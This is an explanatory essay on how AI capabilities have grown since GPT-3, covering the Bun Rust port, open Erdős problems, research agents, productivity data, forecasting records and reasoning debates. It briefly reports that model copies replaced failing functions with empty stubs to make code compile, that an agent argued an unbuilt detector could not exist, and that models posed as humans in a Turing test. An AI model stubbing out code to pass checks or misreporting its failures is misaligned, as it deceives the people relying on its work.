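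Sumner was the only engineer, but he supervised closely and changed the instructions whenever the process went wrong. Early on, copies of the model wiped out each other's changes. Later, when he asked them to make everything compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones.

The work cost about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents per original line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

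Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so independent evidence matters. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which confirms that people are using the port. The main evidence of the port's quality is the test suite, which predates the port and makes over a million checks. The tests missed some faults, since Sumner lists 19 things that the port broke and his team later fixed.

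Translating code is an unusually favourable task because the old program specified what the new one should do and the tests revealed where it fell short. The port succeeded because the model could find and repair its errors over many rounds. Even if it had translated each file correctly 99% of the time, the chance of getting all 1,448 right without repairs would have been about one in two million.

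GPT-3 could not have done this work in a similar way. The average file had 370 lines, which would probably not have fitted into its input window even without the translation. The port is therefore strong evidence that models can do a new kind of task, though the harness that coordinated 64 copies was partly responsible for the result.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, selected 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with up to 72 hours and $300 per attempt, no internet access and no human guidance. The model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

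GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 open problems, and the other four models solved none. The best models of late 2026 have solved all of FrontierMath's Tier 4, where the answers are already known, so open problems of this standard are much harder for them.

In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems. It solved two of the five in all ten of its attempts at them, and the other three in 4 of 10 attempts. All 172 of its attempts at 56 of the remaining problems failed. Its success therefore depended much more on the problem than on luck. The cost per solved problem was about $10,000 in the first run and about $44,000 across all attempts.

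One of the five problems dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be. In this example it is 8, half of 2⁴, but in the set 3, 5, 6 and 7 it is only 7. He conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough.

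With Lean, nobody has to trust the model's claim to have found a proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes of ten other results from Astra. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that Epoch AI had used a model to write. Requiring a Lean proof can also understate a model's ability, because translating a proof into Lean may take more work than finding it. An OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem in 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

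Quanta Magazine reports that many mathematicians see this year's advances as a phase transition in what models can do. But scores of 2 and 0 out of 68 are weak evidence for a sudden change, because a model with a 1% chance of solving each problem would score zero about half the time.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes everyone's attempts at any cost, so it is not a success rate.

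### Research papers that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) on work that no program can check. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper on each question. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

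The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, fixed faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to work around a software bug, add a day to the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The graders still rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was poor judgement. The agents began with ideas much like those of the original authors but abandoned them after tests too small to be conclusive. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after 5. The other failed to build a certain kind of detector and then argued that no such detector could exist. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

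The agents failed in these cases despite receiving feedback. AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats to weak results instead of starting again. They needed a better idea to address the criticism, whereas a failed test in the Bun port showed something specific to repair.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. But when one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, the model failed in similar ways. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* describes a larger trial with slightly older models, in which three agents wrote 39 papers each and none of the papers came close to the standard of a leading conference. In a test by Garikaparthi,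 Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 did improve on existing methods in 1 of 15 runs.

Agents do better when a job has a clear end. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. Development cost $25, but here too the agent managed its resources badly, spending about $975 on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved the app.

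### More code than finished software

Demirer and colleagues looked for changes across a whole field, using data on more than 100,000 people. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

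| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times as many |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times as many |
| Software releases | 1.3 times as many |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The two figures are not quite comparable because the researchers did not calculate how agents that work alone affected releases, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

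Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. For example, if writing code is 23% of the work behind a release, making it instantaneous raises the number of releases by only 30%.

Some of the extra software may also have little value. The number of new apps rose in most of the app stores the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The researchers cannot tell whether the apps are poor or users haven't found them. Developers may adopt AI tools just as they become busier, though the matched groups showed similar trends before adoption.

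Models could have become much more capable even though releases have risen only modestly. But the modest rise is evidence against assuming that software production has sped up as much as the Bun port suggests. Sumner avoided much of the usual delay by leaving most of the code review to the model, and few companies could do that without a test suite as thorough as Bun's.

### A security start-up that saw little improvement

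Some users noticed hardly any progress from newer models. In early 2025, a founder of a start-up that searches companies' code for security holes reported that switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet the previous year had clearly helped, but that the models released since, including the first reasoning models, had made almost no further difference. Founders in other industries had reported the same.

The work was difficult in ways that tests of the time mostly didn't measure. A model had to navigate a codebase too large for its input window, work out what the program was meant to protect, and report only security holes that an attacker could exploit. Models often failed to meet the last requirement and sent customers large numbers of doubtful warnings. A reader suggested that the first reasoning models were poor agents, so their better test scores would not have helped with this work.

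Models seem to have become more useful for security since then. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automatic systems found 54 security flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and 18 that they had not planted. But the systems combined language models with older tools, so the result does not show how much the models contributed. In 2026, Claude Code Security reviewed the Rust version of Bun in 11 rounds, and Sumner's team acted on the findings. He gives no figure for false alarms, which had been one of the start-up's main problems.

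### How selection distorts the picture

Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI results in his field: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Ten announced solutions could come from ten attempts or ten thousand. The same applies to the Bun port, since an engineer whose port failed would have had less reason to write about it.

Even so, one well-checked success shows that a model can do a given kind of task. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof". The checking is essential. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, and Bloom replied that it had only found existing solutions in the literature.

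Selection can also make models look worse. Bloom chose his 68 problems from those still open in August 2026. This excluded problems AI had already solved, and he estimates that three to five of those were of similar quality. Kirgis and colleagues chose questions that demanded original research, so their results may not apply to more routine projects.

Cases like these seldom show what changed in the models, or whether a new model was necessary. After OpenAI announced Astra's ten results in August, people gave one of the problems to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, and both solved it, according to a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Knowing that a solution existed may have helped, but the older models may also have been able to solve the problem before anyone asked them to. GPT-3 is very unlikely to have had such an untested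 ability, because it failed almost all of the much easier problems in MATH.

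## Experiments and forecasting records: how well people judge what models can do

Most people learn what models can do from a few examples, such as a solved Erdős problem in the news or a silly mistake in their own chats, and guess the rest. Researchers have measured these guesses in experiments, and forecasters have published predictions of benchmark scores that we can compare with the actual results. If the guesses are consistently wrong in one direction, the change since GPT-3 will seem larger or smaller than it is.

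### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. It gives a person's belief b that a model f will answer question x correctly, once the person has seen how f answered another question, x′:

belief = b(x | x′, f).

In an online survey, participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, 57 in MMLU and 22 in BIG-Bench Hard, and the survey produced 18,972 judgements.

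For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, but when they did, the changes were regular enough to predict. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey data. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which pair did about 81% of the time. A simpler rule, based only on whether the model people were judging had answered correctly, managed 60%.

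BERT's predictions show patterns in how people judge a language model from its answers. A wrong answer about chemistry makes people doubt the model on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't affect their view of its arithmetic. A wrong answer has a 46% average chance of changing someone's estimate, compared with 32% for a right answer. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colours hardly changes how well people expect the model to do on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer does.

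These habits can make a stronger model do worse on the questions people trust it with. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user trusts the weaker model with arithmetic alone, and it gets everything right. The user then sees the stronger model do multivariable calculus and trusts it with all mathematics. If the user asks it 100 questions of each of the three types, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The stronger model is still more useful unless a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is often true in medicine or law.

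To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them with the formula

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and α sets how much the doubt counts. For users who trust a model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong (α = 1), GPT-4 had the best average score. For users who insist on 99% confidence (α = 99), it had the worst.

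The second result is fragile. GPT-4 scored 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best score at 0.392. With α at 99, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so these scores mean people would give GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates, not people's direct answers. The experiment is better evidence that people are overconfident about models in general than that they are more overconfident about strong ones.

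### Whether people expect AI to find the same things hard

One reason for bad guesses may be that people assume AI has trouble with the same tasks as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection and describe it with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI.

A person with λ = 0 judges the AI on its own terms, and a person with λ = 1 treats it as another human.

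They tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, while the average adult in their sample got 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for humans, including ones that almost every adult could solve.

For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of a random person's chance of solving it by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2 points, but ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

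It makes sense to infer a lot from a person's failure on an easy question. If a good student fails such a question 1% of the time and a weak student fails it 30% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds that the student is weak by 30. But if a good model fails 10% of questions and a weak model fails 30%, regardless of how hard people find them, the same failure should multiply the odds that the model is weak by only 3. Someone who judges the model like a student will draw a far stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

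Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience corrects the error. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether the one they picked had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

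When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended with the best policy and 34% gave everything to the AI. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave it everything. Each group had about 60 people, so the exact effect is uncertain. Giving everything to the AI would also make only a small difference, lowering the expected number of successes from 14.4 to 13.2 over ten problems of each type.

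A third experiment used real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where to install the seat or recommend baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents either humanlike mistakes or stranger ones that were equally unhelpful. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% then asked for a link to Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Dewey was mostly accurate, so both groups had learned little about its overall quality.

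People tend to judge a model's general ability from single answers, which probably makes the change since GPT-3 seem larger than the change in test scores. GPT-3 wrote that a person who drank grape juice was now dead, and a reader would take that error as a sign of very low ability in everything. When later models stopped making such mistakes, their reputation would have risen more than their scores. The same habit can make people underrate a new model if they first see one of its odd failures.

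How hard people find a task can still be a useful guide to how hard models will find it. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, reports higher accuracy on the questions that human experts rated easier. The models' own difficulty ratings were much less informative. METR's time horizons likewise work only because tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for models. Dreyfuss and Raux caution that their results describe an older model, and their school problems may be an unusual case.

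A more careful method is to list which abilities a task requires, and how much of each. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that uses such "ability profiles" to predict scores on unfamiliar tasks. According to the article, claims about AI reasoning contradict each other because they are based on tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities.

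People can also misjudge how useful a model is even when they judge its ability correctly. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking.

### How fluent writing affects judgement

In 2020, readers could barely distinguish short news articles written by the largest GPT-3 model from those written by people. Brown and colleagues showed readers articles of about 200 words, some written by people and others generated by models from real headlines, and asked which were which. Readers were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad control model, 76% about the smallest GPT-3 model and 52% about the largest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

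By this measure, GPT-3 had almost no room for improvement, yet it failed almost all of the MATH problems. A reader who took its prose as a sign of understanding would have overrated it, and would now underestimate the difference between GPT-3 and its successors. Strange mistakes cause the opposite error, so people's impressions of GPT-3 may have depended on whether they read its news articles or its advice about dining tables.

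The Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, lets judges ask questions, which the readers could not do. In the version used in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decides which is the person. A machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person.

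Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, writes very short replies and doesn't pretend to know much.

| Machine | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
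| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 405 billion parameters), with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% |

With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen had earlier found that people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time in an easier version of the test, where each judge spoke to only one partner. They did not test GPT-3, but they cite other researchers' three-way tests of older language models, in which judges spotted the machine more than 90% of the time.

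These pass rates are poor evidence about reasoning. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate without making it better at mathematics. Among other things, it told the model to hide its knowledge, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. ELIZA matched GPT-4o, partly because some judges thought an AI would not be so rude. Judges mostly made small talk, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games.

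Jones and Bergen reply to part of this by arguing that a machine might fail because of superficial habits but can't win through tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. That is a good defence of the test as a measure of how well a model imitates people in a short chat, but it doesn't show that the test measures reasoning. Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at spotting the models.

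### Forecasts of MATH and MMLU

Forecasts are a stricter record of people's expectations, because they give a number and a date. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first round of forecasts with the results.

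| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best MATH score at the start was 6.9%. From that baseline, forecasters expected the odds of a right answer to double, but the odds rose almost fourteenfold. Both the MATH and MMLU results were far outside the range forecasters thought likely.

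Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which made the misses look worse. Timing also mattered, because Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that scores would exceed 50% by 2026, and they did so in 2022.

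A year later, some forecasters had learned from this. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's forecast. GPT-4's MMLU score was somewhat above the middle of his MMLU forecast. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt, but Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

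In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts answered the same questions as superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In the first stage, the superforecasters thought there was only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, but it had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. They raised their forecasts after learning about Minerva, but remained more cautious than the experts. Steinhardt could not yet check the final forecasts for 2024, but he noted that Metaculus gave a 50% chance that MMLU scores would pass a level the superforecasters had thought only 5% likely.

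### The 2022 bet

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet against people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, within a few years. They listed seven milestones:

- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU
- more than 90% on MATH without a calculator
- more than 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test
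- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run using over 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away
- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Barnett and Besiroglu offered two versions of the bet. They would win the first, at even odds, if no more than one of these happened before 2026, and the second, at three to one in their favour, if no more than one happened before 2030. One person took each version. Barnett conceded in March 2023, in the week that OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both conceded years before either deadline because they expected to lose.

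Barnett's account of his mistakes is more useful than the result. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he read the problems, he judged that about 80% needed only routine methods. He had thought that guessing would score 20% on MMLU, but the correct figure is 25%. He had also missed that computing power for training was doubling every six months, fast enough to reach his milestone well before 2030. Only the dishwashing robot still seemed to him as difficult as he had assumed.

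How much he revised his AGI forecast in response to the test scores depended on what he meant by AGI. For a system that scores very highly in college exams, his median date moved from about 2030 to 2025. For one that radically transforms human life, it moved from about 2070 to 2047, which was still more than twenty years away.

The bet is weak evidence of what other people believed. Barnett himself thought he would probably lose the 2030 version and took it because the odds were good. Several readers who expected rapid progress declined to bet, saying that money won in 2030 would be worth little to them if they were right about the danger.

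### Forecasts that were about right, or too high

By the end of 2024, forecasters had become much better at predicting test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts.

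| Test | Best score at the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. In the biggest miss, forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $16 billion a year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

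People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the other forecasters, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that this was the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use.

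*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems soon take over AI research, overestimated the pace of progress, according to its authors' later grading. *2025 in AI predictions* collects public forecasts, including both overestimates and underestimates of progress. One person expected models as good as o3 to run on a computer with 256 gigabytes of graphics memory by the third quarter of 2025, and was wrong by about three months. Another predicted that models would still fail a puzzle about repeated words, and later admitted underestimating reasoning models.

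The largest continuing record is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of leading AI scientists, economists, staff at AI companies, superforecasters and the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In 2026, the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The same experts expect AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century, under a definition that requires AI to beat nearly all professionals at almost any desk job. Nobody can grade that forecast yet, and experts who underestimate benchmark progress may still be right about AGI.

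### Why forecasters were wrong

Forecasters predicting MATH scores in 2021 seem to have expected small steps. They saw a score of 6.9% and added a few points, although scores on a new benchmark often start near zero and then climb steeply. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that LAMBADA scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. By 2025, the median forecaster expected gains of 16 to 36 points in a year on the four tests scored in percentages, and came much closer to the actual results. If people could correct the error by expecting larger steps, the results were probably less unpredictable than they had seemed in 2022.

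The starting score was also misleading because it came from GPT-2, and Barnett noted that the researchers had not given a larger model the same extra training. Some of the rise to 50.3% therefore reflected ability that developers could have drawn out of models that already existed. Minerva added training on much more mathematical text and a better prompting method. A forecaster who looked only at the published record would have missed both.

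Forecasters may have erred partly by assuming that the same tasks are hard or easy for models as for people. They expected too little progress on competition mathematics, which is hard for people, and too much on recognising images with a few pixels altered to fool a model, which is easy for people. But models did better than forecast on video recognition and simple computer tasks, which are also easy for people. With so few benchmarks, the pattern could easily be chance. Barnett's error was also of a different kind, because he misjudged how hard the MATH problems were before he had looked at them.

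The choice of questions matters at least as much. The forecasters of 2021 would have looked too cautious in a contest about mathematics and exams, but could have looked too optimistic in one about household robots or resistance to altered images. The questions are also not independent, because one new model could make several forecasts wrong at once. GPT-4 set the MMLU record in 2023, and a version of GPT-4 with further training set the MATH record that year.

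A forecasting error, however large, measures only how far results differed from what people expected. The 2022 MATH result surprised nearly everyone, but forecasters had not shown that Minerva departed from a trend fitted to earlier models. Finnveden's 2020 extrapolations from GPT-3 came close to GPT-4's average on ordinary language tests, while professional forecasters repeatedly underestimated MMLU scores during the same years.

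## Arguments about how far models are from human reasoning

People who accept the same test scores draw opposite conclusions about how far models are from human reasoning. They disagree mostly about what a high score is evidence of and whether the methods that raised the scores can keep raising them. This makes the question harder to settle than a forecast of a test score, which anyone can check once the date arrives.

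### Comparing models to school pupils

One popular approach is to match each model to a stage of education, as Abram Demski did in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Both want AGI research to stop, but they disagree about how soon it might succeed. The table gives Demski's dates and stages.

| Model | Date | Stage | Months since the previous model |
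|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Elementary school, in writing | — |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Middle school | 8 |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | High school | 16 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undergraduate, in all subjects at once | 33 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Graduate student, in all subjects at once | 12 |

Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence for models to stop improving near human level. If they continued to improve at a similar pace, they would soon pass the best people in every field.

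The stages are loose judgements, and people place the same models at different stages. A chart that Demski also considers roughly right puts GPT-4 at the level of a smart high-school student, one stage lower than his own list does. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) suggests that models arguably finished graduate school in mathematics in February 2026, when they solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in the First Proof challenge. Demski had put a model at graduate level two years earlier.

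No pupil has a model's mix of strengths and weaknesses. Demski notes that GPT-4 did very well on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admission test, but made elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic. GPT-3 likewise wrote convincing news articles but got most four-digit sums wrong. Comparing models to pupils describes the general direction of progress but hides how differently the two succeed and fail.

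Benson-Tilsen objected that models learn mainly from text that people wrote. Imitating people can bring a model up to human level but gives no reason to expect it to go further, so it would be no coincidence if progress stopped there. He compared recent progress to water rising because someone has opened a dam upstream, where the past rise is a poor guide to the future once the dam is fully open.

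Demski conceded that this defeats his argument as he first stated it. He replied that developers had already changed their training methods twice, and that each change raised the limit.

| Training method | Limit on what the model can learn, according to Demski |
|---|---|
| Predicting human text | What people can write in large quantities |
| Learning from human ratings | What people can recognise as a better answer |
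| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | What can be tested automatically |

A reader may recognise a good proof that she could never have written, and a program can check a proof that nobody has found yet. Demski also thinks that models could combine existing knowledge step by step to reach new conclusions, which would take them well beyond any single expert.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that new methods may bring further progress, but says that if progress depends on them, the earlier rise is no longer good evidence of when that progress will come. If carriages had gone from one horse to two, four and eight, it would be a mistake to predict a horse-drawn carriage that could pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented engines.

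Later results support Demski's view of the limit. GPT-6 Astra proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so it could not have copied the proofs from human text. The results also fit his third limit, since a program could check those proofs, whereas agents did badly on research papers that only experts could judge. But Benson-Tilsen's point about prediction still holds, because no one could have predicted from the list of school stages alone that reinforcement learning would work, or how far it would go.

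### The missing update

Benson-Tilsen has another objection, which applies even if scores keep rising. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that when people saw how well language models write, they concluded that the models must be surprisingly intelligent. He thinks they should also have concluded that writing well takes less general intelligence than they had thought, which he calls the missing update.

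An invented example shows how both lessons follow from one observation. Suppose someone gives a new machine a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and thinks it equally likely that fluent conversation does or does not require general intelligence. That gives 100 equally likely possibilities:

- In 10, the machine is generally intelligent and can converse. In 5 of these, conversation requires general intelligence, and in the other 5 it does not.
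- In 45, the machine is not generally intelligent, but conversation does not require it, so the machine can converse anyway.
- In 45, the machine is not generally intelligent, conversation requires it, and the machine fails.

If the machine then converses fluently, only the first 55 possibilities remain:

chance that the machine is generally intelligent = 10/55 = 18%

chance that conversation does not require general intelligence = (5 + 45)/55 = 91%

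The first figure has risen from 10% and the second from 50%. Someone who noticed only the first change would miss the larger lesson.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that people miss the gap between models and human reasoning because they judge models as they would judge a person. When a person talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that she would recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar problem. The essay argues that this inference fails for language models, because developers train them to do well on tasks that are short, easy to score and common in the training data. Demski saw something similar when a model explained textbook category theory to him without any error he could find, then made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly unusual way. He had not yet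 tried this with a reasoning model.

The argument's weakness is that people could use it to explain away any success. Demski worries that people will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI cannot do yet. In the example above, this would be like deciding in advance that no task requires general intelligence. Nothing the machine did, including conversing fluently, would then change the 10% chance that it is intelligent.

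Benson-Tilsen avoids this by naming things he thought language models probably would not do in the next few years:

- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting as human ones
- do insightful science on their own
- match the models of the time with 300 times less training data

He later thought that 1,000 or 3,000 times less data would have expressed his view better, which makes the third prediction harder to refute. But the first two are clear enough that mathematicians and scientists could tell if either one failed.

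Proving an old conjecture does not meet the first condition, because people may have supplied both the problem and its main concepts. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* says current systems are very good at finding and recombining existing ideas, but have not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. The article predates OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs in October 2026, and mathematicians will need some time to judge whether any of those contains an important new concept.

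A narrower version of the argument has become less convincing. GPT-4 solved familiar letter puzzles but often failed when the alphabet was rearranged, so its success was poor evidence of a general skill. By 2026, the best models also did well on unfamiliar puzzles and games. Benson-Tilsen could reply that these are still short tasks with clear scores, which he considers poor tests of general intelligence. That reply would be consistent with his position, but it would mean hardly any benchmark could change his mind.

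### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues that human ability covers a small range on a scale of all possible minds. Nearly everyone has the same kind of brain, so an ordinary person and Albert Einstein would be close together on a scale that also included mice and minds far more capable than ours. The difference between them seems enormous to us because we mostly compare people with other people. If the human range is this small, a machine that improves steadily might spend a long time below human level and then pass everyone quickly.

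On some tests, models took years to cross much of the range of human scores. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored above non-specialists in 2020, and GPT-4 was still slightly below the estimated expert level 34 months later. On MATH, Minerva scored within the range of the six university students in June 2022, and GPT-4 Turbo was still within it in April 2024.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster. Between March and September 2026, the best score with the Standard harness went from almost zero to well above OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score.

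These dates cannot show directly how wide the human range is, because

time to cross the range = width of the range / speed of progress.

A fast crossing could mean that the human range is narrow, or that developers were spending heavily and improving their methods quickly. Test scores are also a poor measure of how wide the range is. Designers usually choose questions that some people get right and others get wrong, so most of the scale from 0% to 100% covers differences between people, even if those differences would be small on a scale of all minds.

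Over a longer period, the history fits Yudkowsky's claim better. More than fifty years passed between ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-3, but models then took less than five years to reach expert scores on MMLU. A narrow range of human ability would explain this, but so would faster progress. At least on these tests, the evidence counts against any version of the claim in which a machine goes from the level of the least able person to that of the most able within days.

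It also matters whether models and people belong on the same scale. One reader of the Demski and Benson-Tilsen debate argued that it seems unfair to demand that a model advance a scientific field, since very few people do. Benson-Tilsen replied that every child has the basic ability. Children work out for themselves what a chair is, then learn the word for it, while language models mostly copy the concept from people. In his view, adults differ in how well they use machinery they all share.

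This is close to Yudkowsky's premise, but it supports the opposite conclusion about current models. If people differ only slightly in their basic machinery, a model could beat most of them in exams and still lack something that even the least able person has. The human-range argument therefore gives no independent evidence of how close models are to human reasoning. It implies a fast crossing of the human range only for a machine that already has the relevant abilities, and the two sides dispute whether language models have them.

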